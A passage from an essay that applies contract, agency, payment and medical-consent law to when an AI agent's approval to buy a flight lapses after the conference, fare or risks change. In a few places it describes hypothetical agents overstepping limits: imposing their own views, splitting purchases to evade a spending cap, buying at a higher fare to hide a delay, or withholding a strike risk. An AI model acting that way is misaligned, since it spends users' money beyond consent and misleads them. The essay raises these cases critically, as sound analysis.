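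Other tenants lost on fairly similar facts. Dr. Smood, a café in Manhattan, could still serve customers at the counter and fill online orders, so the court found only partial frustration. CEC Entertainment, which runs the Chuck E. Cheese chain of children's restaurants, could not operate its arcades or host large parties. But a bankruptcy court reasoned that its leases must still have had some value, because CEC had chosen to keep them for use after the pandemic. The court added that nothing in the lease stopped CEC from opening a different kind of pizza restaurant. In 2021, a federal court in New York expressly disagreed with the Caffé Nero decision.

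An AI agent that applied this test as the courts do would hardly ever conclude that an approval had lapsed. Most restaurants failed the test even though the pandemic had closed their dining rooms, so few changes between Monday and Friday would be large enough to end an approval to buy a plane ticket.

Businesses that want the right to leave a contract over a smaller change have to negotiate for it. Contracts to buy a whole company commonly include a "material adverse change" clause, which lets the buyer withdraw if the target's business deteriorates materially before the sale closes. Schwartz describes the clause as a way to replace the frustration doctrine with a lower threshold. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery adopted his analysis and, for the first time in that state, let a buyer withdraw from a deal under such a clause.

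### The agency test

The law sets a low threshold by default, so a principal doesn't have to negotiate for one. Under § 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances occur from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to its acting. The event doesn't have to be extraordinary or make the action worthless.

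The word "should" makes the test partly objective. An agent that reads the organisers' email loses its authority even if it misses the obvious implication. But if the agent has no way of learning about a change, it has nothing to draw a conclusion from, so its authority presumably continues.

The threshold is higher than materiality. Losing the main speaker *could* change the principal's decision, which makes it material, but under § 3.09 the agent must have grounds to conclude that the principal *would* no longer agree. Many people would go to a conference even after the main speaker dropped out, so the agent still has authority to book unless it knows that this user was going mainly to hear that speaker.

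Whether the agent should stop also doesn't depend on who caused the change. Suppose the conference goes ahead in Lisbon, but on Wednesday the user writes to the organisers to withdraw. Because the user caused the change, they couldn't rely on § 265 to escape a contract. But under § 3.09, an agent that sees the message should stop, even though the user forgot to tell it.

| | Frustration of purpose (§ 265) | Changed circumstances in agency (§ 3.09) |
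|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | An event has destroyed nearly all the value of the deal | The agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree |
| The person could have foreseen it | Suggests that they accepted the risk | Matters only as evidence of what they want |
| The person caused it | They are still bound | Authority can still end |
| Whose interests justify the threshold | The other party's, because it relied on the deal | The principal's |

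Even a dramatic event doesn't end every agency. According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, when war breaks out between the principal's country and the agent's, the effect on the agent's authority depends on the nature of the agency and on the interests of the countries and people involved. An instruction to look after a house might well remain in force during a war that ended an instruction to ship goods across the front line.

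The rule is older than the current Restatement. The general provision in the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) was § 108, which covered events that the principal had not specified but from which the agent should infer that the principal would no longer consent. A typical case is an agent with orders to buy silver who finds that the price has doubled overnight. The American Law Institute's catalogue entry for the current Restatement, *Agency*, describes the older work as "completely superseded", so § 108 is useful as background to § 3.09, not as a competing rule.

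If the organisers change their minds on Thursday and move the conference back to Lisbon, the agent's earlier authority may not return. Section 3.09 uses only the word "terminates", which suggests that the agent needs a new instruction. The older Restatement also allowed for suspension. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* gives the basic rule in § 122, under which a principal's loss of capacity could mean that the agent's authority was "terminated or suspended". Similarly, in contract law, temporary frustration suspends a party's duties until it ends.

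Suspension is the better model here if the user never heard about the move, because on Friday the agent again has good reason to believe that the user wants to go. But if the user heard on Wednesday, they may have made other plans for the week by Thursday, so the agent should ask before it buys.

### Why an agent should use the lower threshold

Contract law is strict because someone else has relied on the deal. By promising the rooms to Henry, Krell gave up the chance to let them to anyone else. The Philadelphia company that didn't want its pelts would have kept the profit if their price had tripled, so it would have been unfair to let it pass the loss to the seller when the price fell. Open Casebook's *Reality and Illusion*, an introduction to this part of contract law, calls the two sides of a fixed-price sale "reciprocal insurers", and insurance is worthless if the insurer can withdraw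 when something goes wrong.

The agent in the Lisbon case has not given up anything comparable by accepting Monday's instruction, and it has no profit to lose if it doesn't book. The agent and the user are also supposed to be on the same side. When an agent stops because the user no longer wants the ticket, neither loses a bargain, so there is no risk to divide between them.

The principal's right to revoke approval at any time is an even stronger reason not to require a drastic change. The user could have stopped the purchase without explanation. If the agent had good reason to expect the user to do so, it would be strange to let it keep spending the user's money until something close to a catastrophe occurred.

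Even if revoking an approval is easy, the user's silence is not always a sign that the approval still stands. An AI agent that monitors the user's inbox may well read the organisers' email before the user does, and in that case the silence is no evidence of what the user wants.

An exception in agency law supports the link between reliance and strictness by setting a high threshold for ending a power that protects someone other than the principal. For example, a borrower may give a lender the power to sell some of the borrower's property if the loan isn't repaid. The Restatement calls this a "power given as security", and it exists for the lender's benefit. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the borrower can't revoke it, and it survives the borrower's loss of mental capacity. It ends when the borrower pays off the debt, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender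 gives it up. It doesn't end because the borrower has a change of mind, even one the lender could easily have predicted.

Finally, stopping usually does little harm. If the agent stops unnecessarily, the user has to answer a message and the fare may rise a little in the meantime, whereas going ahead wrongly may leave the user with a $420 ticket they have no use for. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new system may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The threshold for lapse is the same in such a case, but the agent may need to reach a safe stopping point first. Weighing these consequences to decide whether to ask is a separate calculation.

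### Guessing, reliance and constant interruptions

The lower threshold requires an agent to judge what someone would now want, and it will sometimes be wrong. It might also mistake its own opinions for the user's. An agent that disapproves of flying could read a new report on aviation emissions and persuade itself that the user "wouldn't really want" the ticket.

The wording of § 3.09 gives some protection against this. The test is whether the principal would still assent, so the agent's view of what is good for the principal matters only as far as the principal shares it. This fits DeMott's description of an agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute. The agent also needs to be able to name the circumstance that has changed. If the user asked on Monday for a first-class seat at $2,000 and the agent thinks this is a waste of money, nothing has happened since Monday to end the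 approval. The emissions report is new, but unless the user has shown that such things affect their travel plans, the agent cannot infer from it what they want.

Wrongly concluding that an approval has lapsed is also easier to correct than wrongly relying on it. Lapse only removes the agent's permission to buy the ticket; it doesn't permit the agent to do something else, such as book a holiday in Madrid. If the agent has misjudged the user, the user can tell it to go ahead. This argument is weaker when the user is unreachable and the opportunity is about to disappear. An agent that lets the last affordable seat go because of a wrong guess does real harm that a more cautious test for lapse would have prevented.

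Principals and lawmakers can reduce the guesswork by naming particular changes in advance. For example, under the D.C. Council's statute on powers of attorney (written grants of authority), an agent who is married to the principal loses that authority when someone files for their divorce, unless the document provides otherwise. Nobody has to work out how the principal now feels about the agent. But such a list, like a written scope, covers only the changes somebody thought of, so an agent still needs a general test for the rest.

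Other people may have relied on the approval too. An airline that sells a ticket to an agent can't know that the user's plans fell through two days earlier, and undoing the sale for that reason would be unfair. Agency law treats the seller's position as a separate question. Under § 3.11, the end of an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its *apparent* authority. Apparent authority is the agent's power to bind the principal because a third party reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the agent is authorised. It lasts until that belief is no longer reasonable.

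Chest of Books' *Necessity Of Notice Of Termination Of Agent's Authority* describes *Meeker v. Mannia*, in which Mannia was buying land from Mrs. Meeker. He made a payment to her agent, Liebner, without knowing that Liebner was no longer authorised to receive it. The court held that the payment was valid and that Mannia was entitled to the land. The threshold for an approval to lapse therefore doesn't need to be high to protect sellers. An agent whose authority has ended may still be able to commit the user to a purchase, so it is more important that the agent stop in time.

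Apparent authority doesn't help a colleague who has booked a two-bedroom flat in Lisbon because the user promised to share it. If the agent holds back, the colleague may be left paying for an empty room. The colleague's reliance is a reason to ask the user quickly, and sometimes it is evidence that the approval still holds, since a user who has promised to split the rent might want to go to Lisbon even without a conference. But the user decides whether to keep the promise, and the colleague's interest doesn't authorise the agent to spend the user's money.

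Under § 3.09, not every material change ends an agent's authority, so a low threshold need not make the agent stop so often that it is useless. The agent can ignore a new gate number, a slightly different programme or a change of lecture hall, because none of these would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the user no longer wants to travel. It can also continue if an event would matter to most people but clearly does not matter to this user.

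Some changes will leave the agent unsure. If the organisers cut the conference from three days to one, some people would still fly to Lisbon and others would not. Without more evidence about the user, the agent can't reasonably conclude that they would now refuse, so it still has permission to act, though it may be wise to ask first. The lower threshold looks unworkable when people treat whether the agent has permission and whether it should check first as the same question.

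### If the conference moves online before the purchase

On Wednesday the organisers move the conference online, and on Friday the agent still hasn't bought the ticket. § 265 doesn't strictly apply, because the user and the airline have no contract yet. But an agent could borrow its test and treat Monday's instruction as if it were the contract.

There is a good argument that the user's principal purpose has failed. The user asked for a flight "for the conference", the agent knew this, and the instruction makes little sense without the conference. But the opposing arguments usually win in court. Lisbon is still there, as the fleet was still at Spithead, and a ticket holder can still enjoy the city. A judge who described the purpose as "travel to Lisbon" would find that it had not been frustrated. Conferences have also moved online often enough since 2020 that the user could have foreseen this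 and added a condition on Monday. An agent that followed the case law could therefore conclude that the user had taken the risk, and buy the ticket.

I doubt that anyone would want an assistant who reasoned like this.

Under § 3.09, the agent only has to consider whether the user would still agree to the purchase. The conference was the only reason the user gave for the trip, and the user can watch the video stream without flying to Lisbon. Unless the agent has other evidence, it should conclude that its authority has ended, not buy the ticket, and tell the user why.

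Other evidence could change the result. If the user's calendar shows dinner with an old friend in Lisbon on the Saturday, the agent can't be confident whether the user would refuse or agree, and a short message would settle it.

If the agent buys the ticket on Friday anyway, it oversteps its authority, but the airline will probably keep the money. The user gave the agent access to an airline account and a payment card, and the airline had no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

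### If the conference moves online after the purchase

Now suppose the agent bought the ticket on Tuesday, the day before the organisers made their announcement. It had authority when it acted, and later events don't change that. The user has a contract with the airline, and whether they can get out of it depends on contract law.

They almost certainly can't do so by claiming frustration. The flight is much like the cab to Epsom. Another airline's seat would have done as well, the plane will still fly to Lisbon, and the user could insist on boarding it without explaining why. The user's reason for travelling was not the airline's concern, just as Hutton's passengers were not the steamboat company's. Whether the user gets any money back will depend on the terms of the fare.

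The claim would be stronger if the organisers had chartered a plane and sold seats on it as part of a conference package, at a price that reflected the event. Both sides would then have treated the conference as the basis of the sale, as Krell and Henry did with the procession.

If the user had also asked the agent to pay $60 on Friday for a checked bag, different rules would now apply to the bag and to the ticket it bought on Tuesday. The airline can hold the user to the ticket, because that contract was complete before anything changed. The agent has not yet paid for the bag, and it should conclude from Wednesday's email that the user would no longer want it to buy one.

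## When the price has changed

Suppose the conference is going ahead in Lisbon as planned, but the fare has risen 45%, from $420 on Monday to $610 on Friday. American judges have held businesses to their contracts after bigger increases, but a European bank may need the user to confirm again if the amount changes by even one cent.

### Higher costs as an excuse

Impracticability is the contract rule that deals most directly with rising prices. Section 261 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* sets the same conditions as the frustration rule in § 265, except that the event must have made a party's performance impracticable instead of destroying the party's purpose. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted, excuses sellers of goods on similar grounds.

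Under official comment 4 on § 2-615, which the D.C. Code reprints, increased cost alone does not excuse nonperformance unless an unforeseen event "alters the essential nature of the performance". A rise or collapse in the market does not excuse it either, because people make fixed-price contracts to cover that risk. A severe shortage caused by a war, an embargo or a local crop failure may excuse it.

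In *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States* (1966), a shipowner had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for the US government for about $306,000. Egypt closed the Suez Canal a few days after the ship sailed, so the ship went round the Cape of Good Hope. The detour added about $44,000, or 14%, and the court refused to make the government pay it. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that shipowners are in the best position to work out what another route would cost and to insure against needing it. Open Casebook compares such events to car accidents, whose cost might fall on whoever could best have prevented or insured against them.

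*Iowa Elec. Light and Power Co. v. Atlas Corp* (McManus, 1978) gives more detailed figures. In 1973 Atlas agreed to supply a utility with about 700,000 pounds of uranium concentrate over four years, at a base price that rose from $7.10 to $8.45 a pound. The market price rose from $5.95 in 1972 to $43 in 1977. Atlas's production costs rose too, and it asked for $17.40 a pound.

McManus first rejected the claim because Atlas couldn't show how much of the increase came from its own decisions. When uranium prices rose, Atlas had begun milling poorer ore, which cost more per pound but was worth milling at the new prices. Atlas then submitted figures that excluded the effect of those decisions. McManus adjusted them and calculated a cost of $13.70 a pound, 52.2% above the contract price, and a loss of about $2.7 million. He still refused to change the price. He wrote that courts had generally not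 accepted increases of 50 to 58% as an excuse, that Atlas had been better placed than the utility to judge the risk, and that it had spread its losses by selling to other customers at the new prices.

In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist* (1974), the New York Supreme Court reached the same result for a dairy supplier that had promised a school district milk at a fixed price. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City School District*, the price of the supplier's raw milk had risen by 23%, and an experienced business could have protected itself with a clause that let its own price rise too. The judge quoted an older test, under which something is impracticable if it can be done only at an "excessive and unreasonable cost". That test comes from *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916), in which a builder had agreed to take all the gravel for a bridge from one landowner.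 The California court excused the builder because much of the gravel lay under water and would have cost ten or twelve times the usual amount to dig out.

The best-known exception since then is *Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group* (1980). In 1967, Alcoa had agreed to smelt aluminium for Essex until 1983, with part of the price tied to a wholesale price index. After the oil embargo of 1973, the cost of electricity rose much faster than the index, and Alcoa expected to lose more than $75 million over the remaining years. The judge kept the contract in force but rewrote the price so that Alcoa would make a profit of one cent a pound, subject to the contract's existing price ceiling. The parties settled before an appeal court could rule, and American judges have rarely done anything similar since.

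All these sellers had already promised something at a price. Here, the airline has not promised to sell at $420, and the user has not promised to buy. If the agent treated Monday's instruction as a fixed commitment and applied the courts' percentages, it would pay $610 without asking. It would also pay $639, the fare after a 52.2% rise like Atlas's. After a purchase, the same strictness protects the user. If the agent had bought the ticket on Monday and the airline's costs had then risen by 45%, the airline would normally still have to fly the user to Lisbon for $420.

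### Rules that make the parties renegotiate

Some other legal systems give relief for hardship, meaning a change that leaves a contract possible to perform but badly unbalanced. German courts revived this relief after the First World War, and it has been in § 313 of the German Civil Code since 2002. A party can demand new terms if the circumstances on which the contract was based have changed seriously, the parties would have agreed on something different had they foreseen the change, and it would be unreasonable to hold that party to the old terms. The court must consider who bore the risk under the contract. If new terms are impossible or unreasonable, the disadvantaged party can withdraw.

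French civil courts refused to adjust contracts for changed circumstances for well over a century. Article 1195 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, now lets them do so if an unforeseeable change has made performance excessively expensive for a party that had not accepted the risk. That party must first ask the other to renegotiate. If the talks fail, a judge can revise the contract or end it.

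The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules that parties to international contracts can adopt, take a similar approach in articles 6.2.1 to 6.2.3. Hardship exists when events "fundamentally" alter the balance of the contract, by making one side's performance more expensive or by reducing the value of what it receives. The official comment in the 1994 edition suggested that a change of 50% or more would probably be fundamental. The 2004 edition dropped this figure, but it shows how much the systems differ. Atlas's 52.2% increase would have been large enough under the 1994 comment, although Atlas might still have lost because it could have foreseen some of the increase. The Lisbon fare of $610 would have been $20 below the $630 needed for a 50% increase.

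The procedure is more useful to an agent than the threshold. When a deal becomes much worse for one side, that side tells the other what has changed and proposes new terms. An agent can do the same with its principal: "The fare is now $610. Shall I buy it, look for another flight or leave it?"

Under article 1195, the party asking to renegotiate must keep performing in the meantime, and under the UNIDROIT Principles a request for talks does not by itself justify stopping. The agent should not copy this part of the procedure. These rules protect the other party, which is relying on the contract. The agent's user isn't relying on a purchase at $610, so the agent should wait for the user's answer before it pays. Even in American sales law, comment 7 on § 2-615 allows a seller some delay while it makes a good-faith attempt to readjust the terms.

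### Price and the agent's authority

The test in § 108 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* was whether the agent should infer that the principal would no longer consent. Section 109 applied that test to changes in business conditions or in the value of whatever the agent was to buy or sell. The standard example is a doubling in the price of silver. The current Restatement has no separate rule for price changes and covers them under § 3.09.

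Section 109 gives no percentage, and it can apply even if the agent gets exactly the price the principal named. Suppose a user tells an agent to sell an old guitar for $300. Before a buyer turns up, a famous musician plays the same model on television, and similar guitars start selling for $3,000. If a buyer then offers $300, the offer matches the instruction, but the agent should realise that the user would no longer accept it.

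Unlike most other changes, price changes often reverse. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a change in value may lead an agent to infer that its authority is suspended, not ended. If the Lisbon fare is $610 on Thursday and falls to $425 on Friday, the agent has no reason to treat Monday's instruction as void and should buy the ticket.

The weakness of § 109 is that two sensible agents could disagree about whether the user would pay $610. An agent that holds the user's card could also easily assume wrongly that the user would, because it can finish the task by buying but not by asking.

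### Payment rules about the amount

Payment law leaves much less to judgment. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks and other payment companies to check a customer's identity in at least two independent ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint, before most online payments. For remote purchases, the check must be tied to a specific amount and payee. The customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code the check produced. A user who confirmed a $420 payment on Monday would have to confirm again on Friday if the fare had risen by even one cent.

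The directive has exceptions, such as small payments and later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. It also lets a merchant charge a card without the customer present if the customer agreed in advance. If the customer did not agree to an exact amount and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances, they have eight weeks to ask for a refund. This test looks more like § 109, but it applies after the payment has been made.

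PSD2 is still in force, though the EU is about to replace it. A new directive and a directly applicable regulation will repeal it, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted both texts by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026, as the payments specialist Matt Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). As of November 2, the European Parliament had not yet voted on them. Most of the regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so those provisions are unlikely to apply before autumn 2028.

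In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026), Berryman argues that the Council's text does not let AI companies avoid the identity check by treating an agent's purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), like a monthly subscription charge. A customer who says "buy me this" has started the payment. The MIT exception also requires an agreement between the customer and the merchant, and a user who tells an AI agent to buy a flight has usually agreed nothing with the airline.

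In the United States, Regulation E has a less strict rule for recurring payments from a consumer's bank account. If the next payment will differ from the last one, or from the amount the consumer approved in advance, the payee or the bank must give written notice of the amount and date at least ten days before the payment. The consumer can choose to be notified only of payments outside an agreed range, or of changes larger than an agreed amount. The payment then goes ahead unless the consumer stops it at least three business days beforehand.

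Under this rule, silence counts as agreement only after the consumer has received the figure and had some time to object. The rule doesn't cover a single flight, and ten days' notice would be too long for airfares. The agreed range would suit a standing approval, though. A user who says "book my flights to all of this year's conferences" could tell the agent to book fares up to $500 and ask about anything higher.

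### Recording a limit that others can check

If the agent alone keeps track of the limit, nobody else can stop it from paying $610 by mistake. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for putting the limit into a signed record that other companies in the transaction can check. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

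AP2's documentation gives two examples of purchases an agent might make while the user is away: a pair of shoes "when the price drops below $100" and two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants. The user then approves this and confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint. The approval screen runs on ordinary software rather than a language model, which could misreport what the user was agreeing to.

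This produces two records, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls open mandates. An open Checkout Mandate describes what the agent may buy, and an open Payment Mandate describes how it may pay. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*, the payment limits can include a budget, an amount range, a list of payees and a date range. The AP2 specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

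When the agent finds a ticket, the airline signs the details of the sale, and the agent signs a closed version of each mandate for that exact purchase. The airline then checks that the ticket fits the open Checkout Mandate, and the company that holds the user's payment details checks the price against the open Payment Mandate. Both must use fixed code for these checks, not a language model, because AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. If the user set a limit of $500, the payment company must refuse a fare of $610 and return an error. The agent may send each company only the limits it needs for its check, so an airline that doesn't process the payment itself need not learn that the user was willing to pay up to $500.

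The weak point is the step before signing, when the agent turns the user's request into a list of limits. The specification doesn't cover how the agent does this. If the user says "the usual budget" and the agent writes $700, every later check will enforce $700 unless the user notices the error on the approval screen. Like OpenAI's scope record, a mandate also covers only the changes that somebody anticipated.

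### When the user disputes the purchase

Suppose the agent pays $610 and the user wants the money back. In the United States, whether they can get it back depends partly on the card. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Regulation E, which covers debit cards, presumes that a consumer authorised a transfer from their bank account if they gave an agent the means to make it, even if the agent went beyond what they intended. For credit cards, apparent authority is enough to make a payment authorised. But a credit card holder can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, in which case the merchant usually bears the loss. An airline that provides the seat it sold has delivered what it promised, so a complaint only about the price looks weak with either type of card.

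That leaves a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, notes that there is no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's preset spending limit.

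In Europe, by contrast, a payment is authorised under PSD2 only if the payer consented to it, as the law firm Ashurst points out, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to focus on whether the user agreed to the specific payee, amount and timing. But a user who lets an agent choose within limits has agreed to something vaguer than a specific amount. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the problem as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome, and says the industry still needs a better answer to what counts as consent.

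AP2's records would help establish the facts once a dispute begins. Anyone holding the records can check that nobody has altered them and see what the user and each company saw. But how banks and merchants should use this evidence to decide who pays is "outside the scope" of the specification.

Without linked records, it can be hard to establish what happened. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after the user told it to find one for less than $30 but not to buy it. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop may have seen only a valid access token, a digital pass that the user approved weeks earlier for shopping in general.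 A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require such agents to keep real-time records, but would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

A wildly wrong price may not be enough to undo a purchase. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, a fault left the exchange with almost no current offers. Its software then classified some customers as having too little security for their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2's trading program, whose programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

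Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The majority held that the programs did only what people had told them to do, so what mattered was what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would buy at such a price by mistake, and he had not set out to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

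A customer whose software pays 250 times the market price may therefore be bound by the purchase, which is a strong reason to set a price limit before the agent buys. The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent. B2C2's program could not recognise an absurd price, but a language model can, and the model's developer may never have thought about the item the agent is buying. Courts have not settled whose knowledge would matter in that case.

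### The fare at $610

The table shows the result if the agent borrows each rule to decide whether to go ahead. In the last column, the fare has dropped to $180 because the airline is now offering a worse ticket.

| Rule | $610, no limit set | $610, limit of $500 | $180, worse ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impracticability | Buy, since 45% is an ordinary rise | Don't buy | No answer, because the rule is about cost |
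| UNIDROIT hardship, with the 1994 guide | Buy, since the rise is under 50% | Don't buy | Depends on how much value the ticket has lost |
| § 109 | Buy only if the user would still agree | Don't buy | Buy only if the user would still agree |
| EU authentication | User must confirm $610 | User must confirm $610 | User must confirm $180 |
| Regulation E notice | Tell the user first | Tell the user first | Tell the user first, unless they chose a range that includes $180 |
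| AP2 | Payment passes | Payment refused | Payment passes unless the mandate rules out the ticket |

For a purchase that hasn't happened yet, § 109 is the best of these tests, because only the user's wishes are at stake. The agent may already have evidence of those wishes. If it has read the email in which the user says their department pays up to $500, it knows that the user would have to find the other $110 or ask for an exception, so it shouldn't buy. If instead the user is giving the opening talk and has told the organisers "I'll be there whatever it costs", the agent can go ahead.

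If the agent has neither piece of evidence, it should ask the user. The user accepted a fare of $420, but the agent can infer very little from that about whether they would spend $610. This is partly a question of scope. Monday's instruction set no price limit, but it would be odd to read it as approval for any fare.

The agent should measure the rise from the price the user saw. Four daily increases of just under 10% take the fare from $420 to $610. An agent that compared each day's price only with the previous day's might find each increase acceptable and miss the total rise of 45%.

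Percentages can also be misleading. A 45% increase on a $4 coffee is $1.80, and few people would want a message about it. A 5% increase on a $30,000 car is $1,500, which most people would want to hear about. The agent should also consider whether the user can cancel, since they can still change their mind about a refundable $610 ticket. It should check the alternatives too, because if another airline has a similar flight for $440, the user probably doesn't need to decide about the $610 ticket.

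If the agent could have bought the ticket for $420 on Monday but put it off, the user has good reason to complain. The delay doesn't make them any more willing to pay $610, and the agent must not buy at the higher price to cover up its mistake.

### With a limit of $500

If the user said on Monday "no more than $500", the agent doesn't have to guess which fares are approved. A fare of $610 is outside the approval's scope, and so is one of $505, even if the agent feels sure that the user wouldn't mind the extra $5. The agent can tell the user that the fare is over the limit and ask whether to buy it anyway. Keeping to the limit helps the user plan, because they know the most that the agent will spend without checking.

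By setting a limit, the user has also shown that they would accept prices below it. If the fare rises to $480 and is still under the limit, the rise alone is no reason to interrupt them. But an agent that finds the same seat at $480 and $430 should buy the cheaper one.

It may be unclear what counts towards the $500. Suppose the fare is $460 and a checked bag costs $60, for a total of $520. The purchase is over the limit if the user meant the whole cost of flying to Lisbon, but not if they meant only the ticket. The agent should find out which the user meant before paying, and it must not get round the limit by buying the bag separately afterwards. If the airline charges in euros, a card fee or a change in the exchange rate could also push the final charge over $500.

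If the agent ignores the limit and pays $610, the user may still have to pay the bill because the agent had apparent authority. A limit in an AP2 mandate protects the user better than one given only to the agent, because the payment company has to refuse a charge above it.

### When the fare goes down

Suppose that on Friday the agent finds a fare of $180. If the flight and its conditions are the same and the airline is just having a sale, the agent should buy the ticket without asking again, because the only change is that the user saves $240.

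A low price can also be a sign that the ticket is different. The cheap fare may be for a flight that lands after the conference starts, or it may not include a bag or allow changes. Goodwin describes a connecting flight that meets all of a user's stated requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that the agent had no authority to buy it, because a ticket obviously has to be usable.

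Most of the payment rules would not catch this. In Europe the user would have to confirm the new amount, but a screen that shows only "$180" and the airline's name might make them more likely to approve it. A $500 limit in an AP2 mandate would allow a $180 fare. The airline's check of the items would catch the problem only if the open mandate described the flight in enough detail, for example by giving a latest arrival time.

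When the agent rechecks the price just before paying, it therefore has to compare the tickets as well as the fares to find out why the price fell. If the $180 ticket has a tight connection, the agent can tell the user and mention that the direct flight is still $420. The user may be glad to save the money and take the risk, but accepting a worse flight is a different decision from the one they made on Monday.

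A fare of $1.68, one 250th of the original, is almost certainly a mistake. The airline might cancel the ticket, and in many legal systems it could do so if the buyer knew about the mistake. A user who had booked a hotel because of that ticket would then have to buy another ticket at whatever the fare was by then. Before buying, the agent should tell the user that the airline might cancel the ticket.

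## When a new risk has appeared

Suppose the conference is still in Lisbon and the fare is still $420, but on Thursday the ground staff at Lisbon airport announce that they may strike on the day the user flies home. Many people would make the trip anyway, so the agent can't conclude that the user would no longer agree. Under § 3.09 of the Restatement of Agency, it still has authority to buy the ticket. But most people would want to hear about the possible strike first. Medical law has a test for this kind of information, with a lower threshold than the agency test.

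### What a doctor has to mention

The test comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, especially around the shoulders. A diabetic mother had a 9 to 10% chance of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Doctors can usually free the baby, but about 1 in 500 of these emergencies causes nerve damage in the baby's arm, and in fewer than 1 in 1,000 a trapped umbilical cord causes cerebral palsy or death.

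Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan didn't mention that the shoulders might get stuck. She thought a serious injury was very unlikely, and she expected women who heard about the problem to ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. She advised a vaginal birth, with a caesarean if difficulties arose, and Montgomery accepted. The baby's shoulder got stuck, and he was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared. The lack of oxygen gave him cerebral palsy.

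The Scottish courts asked whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted McLellan's silence as proper. Some expert witnesses thought it reasonable, and Montgomery lost. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour and replaced this test. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

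The court reasoned that identifying the risks takes medical skill, but deciding whether a patient should hear about them does not. Patients may have reasons for their choices that have nothing to do with medicine. Under the old test, what a patient learned could also depend on how much her doctor respected patients' right to choose.

McLellan testified that Montgomery would certainly have asked for a caesarean if she had known about the risk. McLellan gave this as a reason for not telling her, but the court treated it as further evidence that the risk was material. An AI agent could make the same mistake by not mentioning the strike because the user might cancel the trip. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice they think unwise.

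Montgomery sued for negligence, whereas Anna Mohr, whose surgeon operated on the wrong ear, sued for battery. McLellan carried out the kind of delivery Montgomery had agreed to, but didn't give her information she needed when she agreed. A material risk therefore gives the doctor a duty to tell the patient, but doesn't by itself cancel the consent. An agent can follow this rule alongside § 3.09 by telling the user about the strike before buying the ticket, if there is time.

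The court said that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the treatment matters to them, and the alternatives and their risks. The judges accepted that this would make lawsuits harder to predict. They also warned that doctors don't fulfil the duty by bombarding patients with technical details or routinely asking for signatures. Patients may decline to hear about risks, and a user could likewise say, "I'm going whatever happens, so don't tell me about strikes."

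### Operations agreed before the pandemic

The risk in Montgomery's case already existed when she agreed to the birth plan. In early 2020, by contrast, hospitals had waiting lists of patients who had agreed to operations before anyone had heard of COVID-19. The operations and the reasons for them hadn't changed, but patients could now catch a new disease in hospital, and nobody knew what it would do to someone recovering from surgery.

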